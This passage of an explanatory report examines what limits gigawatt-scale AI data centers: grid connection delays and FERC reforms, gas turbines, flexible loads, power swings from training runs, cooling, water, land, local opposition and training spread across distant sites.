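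This measure also excludes the time a developer spends finding land, negotiating with the utility and ordering equipment. The 55-month wait is a year longer than the slowest construction in the 2025 data. A company that started construction and the wait for grid power on the same day would finish its buildings before it got that power, unless it found a faster way to connect.

### New US rules have not yet shortened the wait

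The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between US states, began to address large loads after the energy secretary told it in October 2025 to consider new rules. The proposal generally defined a large load as one above 20 MW, so a 1.3 GW site is 65 times the threshold.

In December 2025 FERC ruled that PJM, the grid operator for a region stretching from New Jersey to Illinois, had unreasonable rules for loads located beside power plants, according to BCLP's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. A month later FERC approved a special study process for large loads in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central US, according to the law blog Climate Solutions Law.

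FERC went further on 18 June 2026, ordering all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for large loads or change them. It listed five areas for reform, including faster studies, fair sharing of transmission costs and new services for customers who can reduce their use. The law firm Foley & Lardner notes in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* that the orders did not change any rules by themselves. They also did not cover regions without one of these grid operators, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* that FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act.

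The operators filed their proposals on 16 November. PJM wants to study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). If FERC agrees and PJM keeps to the schedule, developers would find out much sooner what a connection requires, but they would still have to wait for the lines and transformers.

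### Generating power on site

A developer can avoid the wait for grid power by installing gas turbines. xAI did this at its first Colossus site in Memphis. When the site doubled to 200,000 GPUs in 2025, it relied partly on gas generators until the grid could supply 300 MW, according to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the US power industry's research institute. Epoch AI reports that Colossus later used grid power when demand was low and its own generators at peak times.

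In 2025 Epoch AI knew of off-grid supplies of hundreds of megawatts at Colossus and a Meta site, but of no plans to generate more than 1 GW off the grid at an AI data center. Turbine orders have grown a lot since then, so larger projects may now exist. Generating more than 1 GW from gas requires a major pipeline. At 40% efficiency, 1.3 GW takes about 7 million cubic metres of gas a day.

An off-grid site also needs spare turbines because it cannot draw on the grid when one breaks down. A site that needs 1.3 GW would require four 400 MW turbines plus one spare, for a total of 2 GW. With 50 MW turbines, it would require 26 plus three spares, for a total of only 1.45 GW. Small turbines are also quicker to get. According to Utility Dive, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors in 2025 that data centers' urgency favours small turbines in the short term, but that buyers will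 favour large ones in the 2030s because they are more economical.

Large gas turbines now take years to arrive. GE Vernova's backlog of orders and reservations grew from 100 to 116 GW in the second quarter of 2026, and the company was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). It shipped only 3 GW that quarter and signed contracts for 20 GW (Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). At a production rate of 20 GW a year, the backlog would take almost six years to fill. The company plans to reach 30 GW a year in 2030 if orders hold up.

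Siemens Energy has a gas turbine backlog of 69 GW and a waiting time of about three years, according to Jaffe. The company expects demand to remain high, possibly through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). A developer who orders a large turbine today may therefore wait about as long as they would for a grid connection, and only those who reserved early will save much time.

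Price is less of an obstacle. An analyst estimated in 2025 that US turbine orders cost about $2,500 per kilowatt, and Strazik called this a fair illustration of the market. At that price, 1.3 GW of turbines would cost $3.3 billion. Epoch AI puts the total cost of a site at about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Turbines would add less than a tenth to that total, so a developer can afford to pay extra for them if it gets the chips running sooner.

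### Building beside a power plant

A site next to an existing power plant needs fewer new transmission lines. Among US gas plants, Epoch AI found the most spare capacity, about 800 MW, at Rock Springs in Maryland. That plant runs only when demand peaks and generates 2% of its potential annual output. But a site that used the plant's full capacity all year would take power that the grid needs at those peaks.

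The same problem arises at a nuclear plant that already runs around the clock. If a data center takes the plant's output, other customers need a replacement, and somebody has to pay for the lines and backup power that the site still uses. FERC tried to settle who pays in PJM with its December 2025 order, and issued a further order on the case in June 2026, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). Norris and colleagues write that building beside power plants is not regarded as a long-term solution for the whole system.

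### Using less at peak hours

Grids have spare capacity most of the time, because utilities build them for a few hours of extreme demand each year. In the 22 US grid regions that Norris and colleagues studied, average demand was 53% of the peak. They asked how much new load these regions could serve without new power plants if the new users drew less power whenever demand came too close to the peak.

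Their data covered every hour from 2016 to 2024, in regions that account for 95% of US peak demand. For each region, they took the highest demand seen in summer and in winter as the limit for that season. They then added a constant new load L to every hour's actual demand D. When the total exceeded the limit M, the new load had to give up the excess:

cut = max(0, D + L − M)

If the limit is 100 GW and existing demand reaches 97 GW, a new load of 5 GW must give up 2 GW, or 40% of its power. The researchers added up these cuts over each year and divided them by the energy the new load would have used at full power. They then looked for the value of L that made this share, averaged over the nine years, equal to a chosen maximum share.

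| Share of energy given up | New load | Hours a year with any cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

In the first row, the US could add 76 GW of data centers if they cut their power use by an average of a quarter for about 85 hours a year. This result is often repeated as a claim that they would have to switch off for 22 hours, which is a quarter of one percent of a year. Customers in existing programs accept similar flexibility. One program in California lets the utility interrupt them for up to 180 hours a year.

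A data center can draw less power from the grid by running its chips more slowly, pausing a training run or switching to its own power. Moving a Vera Rubin rack from its highest power profile to its lowest cuts its power use by 31%, a little more than the average cut in the study. A battery could also replace the grid power. For a 1.3 GW site, replacing a quarter of its power for 1.7 hours takes about 570 megawatt-hours (MWh) of storage, and replacing all of it for that long takes 2,200 MWh.

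A site loses far less computing time to these cuts than to waiting for a connection. Connecting one year earlier gains it 8,760 hours, about as many as it would lose in 400 years of cuts at 22 hours a year.

The 76 GW may not all be available. Norris and colleagues acknowledge that they left out transmission, so a region may have enough power plants while the line to a particular site is full. This matters especially for AI campuses, which draw a gigawatt or more at one point. They also left out how long power plants take to start and how quickly they can change their output.

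Two other assumptions probably make the estimate too high. The study allows demand in spring and autumn to reach the summer or winter peak, but many power plants close for maintenance in those seasons. Because the study averages the cuts over nine years, a year with extreme weather could require far more than 85 hours of them. The assumption of a constant new load lowers the estimate, because data centers usually run below full capacity and would have to give up less than the study assumes.

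Spare capacity used by some new customers is also unavailable to others. Norris and colleagues cite a FERC forecast that US peak demand would grow by 128 GW by 2029, far more than the 76 GW of spare capacity they estimate. They do not claim that flexible loads can replace new power plants. Their estimate supports the claim that many sites could connect sooner more strongly than the claim that any one site could get several gigawatts.

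Regulators have not agreed on how to make data centers reduce their power use. PJM proposed to cut power to large loads that did not bring matching new generation, but FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026. The commission said the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). Voluntary agreements raise fewer legal questions, and several grid operators included flexible loads in their November proposals.

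### Why training makes the load swing

A training site also needs a power supply that can handle very fast changes in demand. In pretraining, all the accelerators calculate together and then wait for data together. An H100 uses about 80% less power while it waits, and the drop happens within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026).

Ordinary electricity use is much smoother because people switch appliances on and off independently, so most of the changes cancel out. The fluctuation of N independent loads grows only with √N, so if 100,000 chips varied independently, their combined swing would be about 300 times smaller than when they vary in unison.

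Utilities can see the training steps in their measurements. Dominion Energy, which serves northern Virginia, recorded data center load rising and falling about once every 2.5 seconds. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that Dominion's engineers first took this for an instability in the grid. Server power supplies smooth the fastest changes a little, so the load of a whole site takes at least about 50 milliseconds to rise or fall.

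The grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, and its automatic controls take up to minutes to adjust the output of power plants. A regular swing can be worse than a random one because large grids have natural rhythms of their own, in which generators in one region speed up slightly while those in another slow down. A load that swings at the same rhythm can build up the motion, as a child builds up the motion of a playground swing. For a simple oscillator at resonance, the response is

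1 / (2ζ)

times as large as it would be for a slow change, where ζ is the damping ratio. With 5% damping, it is ten times as large.

*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) simulated these oscillations on simplified models of the western and northeastern North American grids. They became severe when the data centers' load fluctuated at a frequency that the grid damped poorly. Smoothing the load at the data center worked much better than countermeasures elsewhere in the grid.

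Some utilities now limit how much a site's power draw can oscillate. Southern Company, which serves much of the southeastern US, allows swings of at most 10 MW at 0.1 to 5 times a second, and 2.5 MW at 5 to 55 times a second. If half the IT power of a 1 GW site rose and fell with each training step, the swing would be dozens of times the 10 MW limit.

Operators have two main ways to smooth the load. They can make the chips do meaningless calculations during the pauses, which keeps power steady but wastes energy. They can also store energy near the chips and release it when demand rises. *EasyRider* proposes building this storage into each rack. In a test with power data from a commercial rack, the design stretched millisecond changes in power to 30 seconds or more.

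This takes little storage. If a Vera Rubin rack drops from 187 kW to a fifth of that when a training run stops, the rack must absorb about 0.6 kWh for the grid's supply to fall evenly over 30 seconds. All the Vera Rubin racks in a site with 1 GW of IT power would need about 3 MWh together, less than 1% of the battery needed for an average cut at peak hours. But the storage must absorb or release power very quickly, every few seconds, for months.

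Smoothing the load matters more at an off-grid site, because a few local turbines have to absorb swings in demand that a large grid would spread over hundreds of power plants.

A data center's power equipment can also cause oscillations. Dominion measured one that lasted two hours, at nearly 15 cycles a second. The data center's owner traced it to the input circuits of its UPS units, so smoothing the training load would not have prevented it.

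### When data centers disconnect all at once

On 22 July 2026, a fault on a single 230 kV line in Dominion's territory caused data centers to drop about 3,800 MW from the grid, almost three times the load of a 1.3 GW site. Protective equipment cleared the fault correctly, but the brief drop in voltage caused UPS units to switch to backup power, as their owners had set them to do. The loss of load then raised the voltage, which caused more data centers to disconnect. It was the largest such event PJM had seen, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. A similar fault in July 2024 had removed about 1,500 MW for hours.

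The grid suddenly had 3,800 MW of excess generation, which pushed its frequency up from 60 to 60.092 hertz. PJM could absorb the shock because it is part of a very large grid. Smaller grids can absorb less. In Ireland, faults between 2022 and 2025 cut data center load by up to 387 MW, and in one case by more than half. The Irish grid operator now limits the total data center demand it will accept, based partly on how much it might lose in such a fault. A grid's size can therefore limit how much power a site gets, even where power plants and lines have spare capacity.

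New rules require data centers to stay connected through short disturbances. Since August 2026, large loads in Texas have had to return to at least 90% of their earlier power within two seconds after the voltage recovers. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, adopted its first standards for computing loads in October, but they are not yet enforceable.

Utilities check compliance mainly with computer models, and Cheerla and Yogarathnam found little evidence that the models work. They reviewed 160 documents and found no model of a specific data center that anyone had successfully tested against a new, measured disturbance. In one comparison with real voltage drops, a standard model's current was off by 112% for a deep drop and 22% for a shallow one. Better measurements could help sites connect faster, since utilities have good reason to be cautious when they can't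 predict how a gigawatt load will behave.

### China and the Gulf

China has built transmission lines that carry more than 10 GW, according to Epoch AI, enough to supply a much larger site than a US corridor could. These lines use very-high-voltage direct current. Reactance does not limit a steady direct current, so they can carry full power over much longer distances than alternating-current lines can, though they need expensive converter stations at each end. India and the EU also have high-capacity direct-current lines.

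Despite its better transmission, China does not yet have the largest AI sites. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The comparison fits the view that a lack of advanced chips limits China more than a lack of electricity does, though one site is not enough to prove it.

In the Gulf, single customers already use as much power as a large AI campus. Epoch AI lists a 1.6 GW aluminium smelter in Bahrain and a 1.2 GW one run by the Saudi company Ma'aden. The Bahrain smelter generates its own electricity from gas, which shows that plentiful fuel can support a gigawatt load without a large national grid. A training run's demand is much less steady than a smelter's, so an AI site on the same supply would need more equipment to smooth its load.

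## How do cooling, water, land and local consent limit a site?

Cooling seldom limits the size of an AI campus, because engineers can remove almost any amount of heat if they have enough water, electricity or outdoor equipment. But electricity used for cooling cannot run chips, and water use can lead neighbours to oppose a project. Land costs little compared with the chips, but permission to build on it has become much harder to get. In 2026 New York and Texas paused new projects, and voters in dozens of towns restricted data centers.

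### Why dense racks need liquid

Nearly all the electricity that a rack uses turns into heat. A stream of air or liquid carries away

P = m × c × ΔT

where P is the heat in watts, m the mass that flows past each second, c the heat capacity of the fluid and ΔT the amount by which it warms up.

Suppose water flows through a 120 kW Blackwell rack and warms by 10°C. Heating a kilogram of water by one degree takes 4,186 joules, so the rack needs 120,000 / (4,186 × 10) = 2.9 kilograms of water per second, or about 172 litres a minute. If the water is allowed to warm by 20°C, half that flow is enough.

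Water holds about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so the rack would need 10 cubic metres of air every second. The front of the rack measures about 1.3 square metres. If the equipment blocks half of that, the air must pass through the gaps at 15 metres per second, the speed of a near gale. NVIDIA describes the same problem and says the only alternative is air chilled to below freezing. Fans can cool the racks in ordinary data centers, which use about 10 kW each, according to Epoch AI.

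Blackwell racks still use some air cooling. QCT (2025), which builds them, lists 115 kW of liquid cooling and 17 kW of air cooling per rack, with a liquid flow of up to 130 litres a minute. By the formula above, the liquid would warm by about 13°C. Vera Rubin racks have no fans, according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. At the highest power profile of 227 kW, each would need about 325 litres a minute for a 10°C rise.

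### From the cold plate to the outside air

The heat passes through several stages on its way out of the building:

1. A metal cold plate sits on each chip. Coolant flows through narrow channels in the plate and picks up the heat. Nvidia uses three parts water to one part propylene glycol, which needs a few percent more flow than pure water.
2. Pipes take the warm coolant to a coolant distribution unit. There it passes its heat through thin metal walls to a second loop of water, without mixing with it. This keeps dirt from the building's pipes out of the cold plates.
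3. The second loop carries the heat to equipment outdoors, which releases it into the air.

A site with 1 GW of computing equipment would circulate about 24 cubic metres of water per second through its second loop. That is as much as a small river carries, but the loop reuses the same water.

Cold plates and their fittings add little to the cost of a site. Morgan Stanley estimates that they cost about $56,000 per Vera Rubin rack, according to Tom's Hardware. A 1 GW site could run roughly 4,700 racks at the middle power profile, so its cold plates and fittings would cost about $260 million, less than 1% of the $44 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the whole site.

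### Saving electricity by evaporating water

Operators use three main kinds of outdoor equipment to remove heat. A **dry cooler** blows outside air over pipes of hot water and can only cool the water to a few degrees above the air temperature. A **cooling tower** evaporates some of the water to cool the rest, which in dry air can bring the water well below the air temperature. A **chiller** works like a large refrigerator, using a compressor to pump heat from cool water into warmer surroundings. It works in any weather but uses a lot of electricity, and it still needs outside air or a cooling tower to take the heat away.

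Evaporating 1,000 gallons (3.8 cubic metres) of water removes about 2.5 megawatt-hours of heat. A chiller uses 0.3 to 0.5 kW of electricity per kW of heat, according to the engineering blog manishklach, so it would need 0.8 to 1.3 megawatt-hours to remove that much heat. A thousand gallons of water usually costs a few dollars and a megawatt-hour of electricity several tens of dollars, so an operator with plentiful water has good reason to evaporate it instead of running chillers.

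The table compares the cooling methods for 1 GW of heat on a hot day. The tower's electricity use comes from a Supermicro data sheet, which lists 6.2 kW per megawatt of cooling. No row includes the pumps.

| Method | Electricity | Water evaporated per day | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower alone | about 6 MW | 9.5 million gallons | water supply, humid air |
| Air-cooled chiller | 300–500 MW | almost none | power supply |
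| Dry cooler alone | fans only | almost none | hot weather |

A site's average daily evaporation over a year is lower than its evaporation on the hottest day at full load. NVIDIA puts the water use of conventional cooling towers at 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year. Removing a constant megawatt of heat by evaporation would take about 3.5 million gallons a year, so NVIDIA's figure fits a site running at around three-quarters of its capacity.

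Cooling also uses part of a site's grid power. With a 1.3 GW connection, lowering the peak PUE from 1.4 to 1.2 would free about 154 MW for computing equipment, enough for about 50,000 Vera Rubin GPUs at the middle profile.

### What 45°C coolant changes

Heat flows only from warmer to colder things, so the outside air has to be cooler than the coolant for a dry cooler to work. The hottest weather in which a dry cooler is enough is

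T<sub>air</sub> = T<sub>coolant</sub> − a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>2</sub>

where a<sub>1</sub> is the temperature difference that the distribution unit needs to pass on the heat, and a<sub>2</sub> the difference that the dry cooler needs. One commercial distribution unit that NVIDIA describes needs 5°C. If the dry cooler needs 8°C, then coolant at 30°C requires air no warmer than 17°C, which rules out most of the year in the southern US. Coolant at 45°C, the highest that Vera Rubin accepts, works in air of up to 32°C.

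The air in the Scottish Highlands is almost never that warm, so a site there could do without chillers. Abilene, Texas, reaches about 35°C on an average July afternoon, and Phoenix often passes 40°C in summer. NVIDIA says that even in warmer climates chillers may run on only a few days a year. This seems optimistic for Phoenix unless the operator buys much larger dry coolers or evaporates some water in the hottest hours.

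Even when the chillers have to run, they use less energy if the coolant is warmer. NVIDIA cites an industry estimate that each extra degree cuts the cost of cooling energy by about 4%. If the saving compounds, 15 degrees would cut it by almost half. Warm coolant also suits cooling towers, because desert air at 42°C can be dry enough for a tower to cool water to about 26°C, far cooler than the racks need.

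Climate therefore affects the cost of a site more than its location. Epoch AI finds that companies choose places where they can get gigawatts of power, and many of the largest US sites are in the hot South. NVIDIA's claim of "zero water consumption" applies to its reference design with dry coolers. Operators can still cool the same racks with cooling towers if water is cheap or power is scarce.

### How much water a campus uses

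*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate of 824 MW of IT power for the Abilene campus in November 2026. If a site of that size used conventional cooling towers, it would evaporate about 5.9 million gallons of water a day at NVIDIA's rate. webhosting.today (2026) gives 5 million gallons a day for a large data center and equates this with the water use of a town of 50,000 people. The comparison is reasonable for a campus of about 700 MW that relies on evaporative cooling, but most data centers are far smaller. A campus with dry coolers or air-cooled chillers uses very little water.

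Data centers use little water on a national scale. US data centers directly used about 17.4 billion gallons in 2023, while farms used about 2,000 times as much, according to Epoch AI. But a single 824 MW campus with cooling towers would use about an eighth of that data center total, all from one local supply. Evaporation peaks in hot weather, when farms and households also need the most water. The local utility has to build enough pipes and treatment plants to meet that peak. webhosting.today cites a University of California, Riverside, estimate that this infrastructure for data centers would cost $10 billion to $58 billion across the US by 2030.

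According to *Local Opposition Blocks $68 Billion in US AI Data Centers* (Mills, 2026), Google reported using about 7.7 billion gallons of water across all its data centers in 2024, a significant share of it from areas where water was already scarce. Officials in one Arkansas county banned new data centers until 2031 because of the limited water supply, although no company had proposed one.

### How much land a campus covers

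Epoch AI measured the areas of three campuses by tracing the cleared ground on satellite images. The areas include substations next to each site but not power plants further away.

| Site | Main buildings | Whole site | Buildings' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI Colossus, Memphis | 0.07 km² | 0.39 km² | 18% |
| OpenAI Stargate, Abilene | 0.36 km² | 3.5 km² | 10% |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | not known | 11 km² | not known |

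Epoch AI (2025) wrote in its newsletter that the largest campuses would soon be a fifth the size of Manhattan, a comparison based on Hyperion. Hyperion is about 8 km long, so a signal takes 40 microseconds to cross it.

The racks need hardly any room. About 6,000 Blackwell racks would use the power that Abilene had in November 2026. At half a square metre each, they would cover 3,000 square metres, less than 1% of the area of the main buildings. The rest of the indoor space holds aisles, pipes, electrical equipment and other machines. The 90% of the campus outside the main buildings holds cooling equipment, gas turbines, substations, roads and spare ground, which Epoch AI does not measure separately.

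A developer can build more densely if land is tight. Colossus, at about 300 MW, uses 1.3 square kilometres per gigawatt, less than half the 2.9 that Abilene would use if it reaches its planned 1.2 GW. At Abilene's density, a 10 GW campus would cover 29 square kilometres, about half the area of Manhattan but much less than a large Texas ranch.

Running a site on solar power takes much more land. A site with a 1.3 GW connection that runs at 70% of capacity needs 910 MW on average. Solar farms average about a quarter of their maximum output over a year and take up roughly two hectares per megawatt of capacity, so the farms would cover more than 70 square kilometres. The operator would also need a way to store power for the night.

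Land is a minor cost for data center developers. Mills quotes a homebuilders' lobbyist who said that land prices in some Texas markets had risen from $40,000 to $300,000 an acre. At the higher price, Abilene's 875 acres would cost $263 million, less than 1% of the $32 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the campus. The increase is more likely to affect housing developers, who cannot pay as much.

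Land with both power and local approval is much scarcer. The council of Frederick County, Maryland, approved 2,600 acres for data centers, enough for about 3.6 GW at Abilene's density. Opponents then collected enough signatures for a referendum on whether to overturn the decision, according to MultiState, which tracks state and local legislation.

### States and counties pause construction

Maine's governor vetoed a bill in April 2026 that would have made it the first state to pause large data centers, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on state permits in June. The pause applied to data centers with a peak demand above 20 MW, according to a memo from the North Dakota Legislature (2026). Since 20 MW can power only about 8,000 Blackwell GPUs, every large training cluster would exceed the limit.

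On 14 July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause of up to a year on new hyperscale data centers. The state will use the time to write rules that protect electricity customers and the environment, according to the press release, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the halted projects at $10 billion.

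Texas matters more for AI because developers have favoured the state for its natural gas and light regulation. In August, Governor Greg Abbott stopped new grid approvals until regulators had audited every data center waiting to connect (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The audit covers water as well as power (Kite and Rowe, 2026, *Texas halts power grid connections for new data centers*).

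The Texas grid operator had received requests to connect an estimated 474 GW (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is close to the average output of all US power plants, so developers will never build most of the requested projects. An audit that removed the speculative requests could help serious developers, which may be why industry leaders welcomed it. Policy watchers doubted the audit would slow growth much (Cobler, 2026, *Data center audit lacks specifics*). Gov. Abbott's pause on approvals could delay about 300 large data centers but leaves out many others (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*).

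Local governments have gone further than most states. More than 100 had banned or restricted data centers by August 2026, according to the law firm McGuireWoods's *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Some acted before any developer had applied. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists an 18-month pause in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and a one-year pause in Superior, Wisconsin. The Superior pause followed Google's proposal for a $2 billion site in a neighbouring town.

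### Voters reject data centers

In April 2026, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure that requires the city to get voters' approval for tax increment financing districts above $10 million (Route Fifty, *Data centers hit the ballot this year*, 2026). In these districts, a city pays for a project's infrastructure out of the future taxes it expects from the site. The same week, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed every council member who was up for re-election, largely because the council had approved a $6 billion data center (Canary Media, *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*). In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers by 86% to 14% (CP&DR, *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*, 2026).

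The November elections included 41 local measures on data centers in ten states, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that 77% of voters opposed data center development. These towns are not a random sample, because residents started more than half of the measures, so votes took place mostly where opposition was already strong.

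Opposition is less lopsided in national polls, but it seems to be growing. In September 2025, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby, according to Fortune (2025). By August 2026, McGuireWoods was citing polls in which 70% opposed AI data centers in their communities. The pollsters may have worded their questions differently, so opinion may have changed less than it appears.

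The governors elected in November could do more to limit large sites than the local measures. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have called for pauses on construction, and the governor-elect of Texas urged Governor Abbott to impose one until the legislature could act (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). A long pause in Texas or Georgia would affect far more planned capacity than New York's. But Data Center Watch found little evidence before the vote that the issue consistently decides elections, and the new governors won for other reasons too.

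### Bills, turbines and tax breaks

Electricity bills are one of the most common complaints about data centers. A data center can lower other customers' bills if it pays the utility more than it adds in costs, because it then helps cover the fixed costs. It raises them if the utility has to build expensive equipment and charges the data center too little to cover it. In Georgia, anger over bills helped Democrats win two seats on the five-member utility commission in 2025, and a third seat in November 2026 gave them control, according to Ruddock.

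On-site gas turbines avoid some of these grid costs, but they pollute the air nearby and expose developers to legal risk. Under US law, a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year needs a major permit. Epoch AI notes that xAI may have installed turbines before it had permits. In Memphis, Black-led community groups challenged the pollution from xAI's site, and Mahoney traces much of the current national opposition to that fight. In June 2025, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it intended to sue xAI over the turbines.

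Supporters reply that data centers bring growth and tax revenue to regions that have had little of either, as Fortune reported in 2025. President Trump said that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*). The tax benefit depends on how much tax the state waives. Ruddock cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers will cost the state about $3.3 billion.

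Developers have also begun to fight back against local opposition, with some success, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. Political groups funded by AI investors and executives spent millions on the midterms, but Ruddock found that they gained little from it. New York is instead trying a framework for developers to invest in the communities that host their sites.

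### How many projects has opposition stopped?

The most widely quoted counts of US projects blocked or delayed by local opposition come from Data Center Watch, which sells the industry reports on political risk. It counted at least 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026 (*Q1 2026*). In the second quarter the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion (TechSpot, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026). At Epoch AI's estimate of about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, the projects from both quarters would have a combined capacity of about 6.6 GW. The capacity would be larger if some developers left the chips out of their announced costs.

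A few large projects can dominate these totals. Data Center Watch counted $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $156 billion for the full year, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). The totals also combine cancelled projects with delayed ones, which may still go ahead. The number of opposition groups is a steadier sign of growth. It rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in the first months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

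Many projects are delayed for reasons other than local opposition. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the data centers due worldwide that year could be late because of power constraints, equipment shortages and opposition (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). Latitude Media (2026) reported that only 5 GW of at least 16 GW planned was under construction, and that a quarter of the 140 projects had not disclosed how they would get power.

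## Can one training run be spread across distant sites?

A company can train one model at several distant sites if very fast fibre connects them, or if the sites exchange updates less often. Meta trains models across neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia kept 96% of normal speed in a small test over 1,000 km. No company appears to have published the efficiency of a frontier-scale run across distant campuses. If such runs work well, a developer that needs 10 GW could use ten 1 GW sites, which are much easier to find than one 10 GW site.

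### A 10 GW run over 23 sites

In 2025 Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10 GW training run. The design puts data centers beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern US, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. It joins the sites in a ring with 4,800 km of fibre. Together the data centers would hold about 51,000 Blackwell racks, or 3.7 million GPUs.

The model is a mixture of experts with 72 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 4 trillion. It trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, gives about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations. The GPUs could finish these in 100 days at 30% of their peak speed.

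The sites use data parallelism, so each one holds a full copy of the model, and they exchange gradients once per update.

The time between updates depends on the batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the weights, but beyond a "critical" size, more text improves the estimate little. Epoch AI puts this size at 1.1 billion tokens for such a run. With batches of that size, training takes about 1.8 million updates, so a 100-day run allows 4.8 seconds for each.

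The exchange of gradients takes

t = 16N / B + d / v

where N is the total number of parameters, 16 the number of bits per gradient, B the bandwidth between neighbouring sites, d the length of the ring and v the speed of light in fibre. The design assumes 6 petabits per second (Pb/s), or 6,000 Tb/s, in each direction. Sending the gradients takes 0.192 seconds and the light needs 0.024 seconds to travel 4,800 km, for a total of 0.216 seconds. The switches at the 23 sites add less than a millisecond. Even if every GPU sat idle during every exchange, the run would take only 4.5% longer.

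Two partial sums of the gradients travel around the ring in opposite directions. Each site adds its own gradients to the sum it receives and passes the result to the next site. The two sums meet at one site, which sends the total back in both directions. The design splits the gradients into 23 parts, each with a different meeting site, so that all the links stay in use.

The network is cheap compared with the data centers. A 6 Pb/s link needs about 120 pairs of fibres, each carrying 64 wavelengths at 800 Gb/s. Epoch AI estimates $290 million for the fibre and its installation and $120 million for switches. The $410 million total is less than 1% of the $90 billion that the data centers would cost, excluding chips.

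### The assumptions that matter most

**Batch size** has the largest effect on the result. The 1.1 billion tokens are an extrapolation that assumes the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. DeepSeek-V3, which trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, used batches of at most 63 million. Scaling up from that batch by the same square-root rule gives about 730 million tokens. Epoch AI's later article *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses a power of 0.3 instead of 0.5, which would give only 275 million from the same starting batch.

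| Batch size | Time per update | Added training time if nothing overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion tokens | 4.8 s | 4.5% |
| 730 million tokens | 3.2 s | 7% |
| 275 million tokens | 1.2 s | 18% |
| 63 million tokens | 0.27 s | 79% |

DeepSeek may have chosen a batch below the critical size, so the estimates in the lower rows are probably too pessimistic. The sites can also send the gradients of the last layers while still computing those of earlier layers. Even so, a run with much smaller batches would need more bandwidth or a method that exchanges data less often.

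**The number of laps** matters much less. A simpler version of the ring all-reduce goes around twice, once to add up the gradients and once to distribute the total. The second lap would add 24 milliseconds, for a total of 240, still within Epoch AI's limit of 250. Fibre routes can also be longer than the distance on a map. Nvidia measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between two sites about 1,000 km apart, twice what a straight fibre would take. With two laps on routes twice as long, the exchange would take 288 milliseconds, or 6% of the time per update.

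**Bandwidth** is harder to judge because companies publish little about it. In a 2025 speech, Microsoft's Scott Guthrie said that the company's long-distance AI network supports up to 400 Tb/s, according to notes by the supercomputing specialist Lockwood. That is a fifteenth of what the design needs for each link. Guthrie may have meant the total for the whole network, which would make the gap larger. By contrast, Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes capacities of 16 to 48 Pb/s between a pair of regions, but doesn't give the distance.

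| Bandwidth between neighbouring sites | Time for one exchange | Share of a 4.8-second update |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Tb/s (Microsoft) | 2.9 s | 60% |
| 6 Pb/s (the 10 GW design) | 0.22 s | 4.5% |
| 16 Pb/s (Meta, low end) | 0.10 s | 2% |
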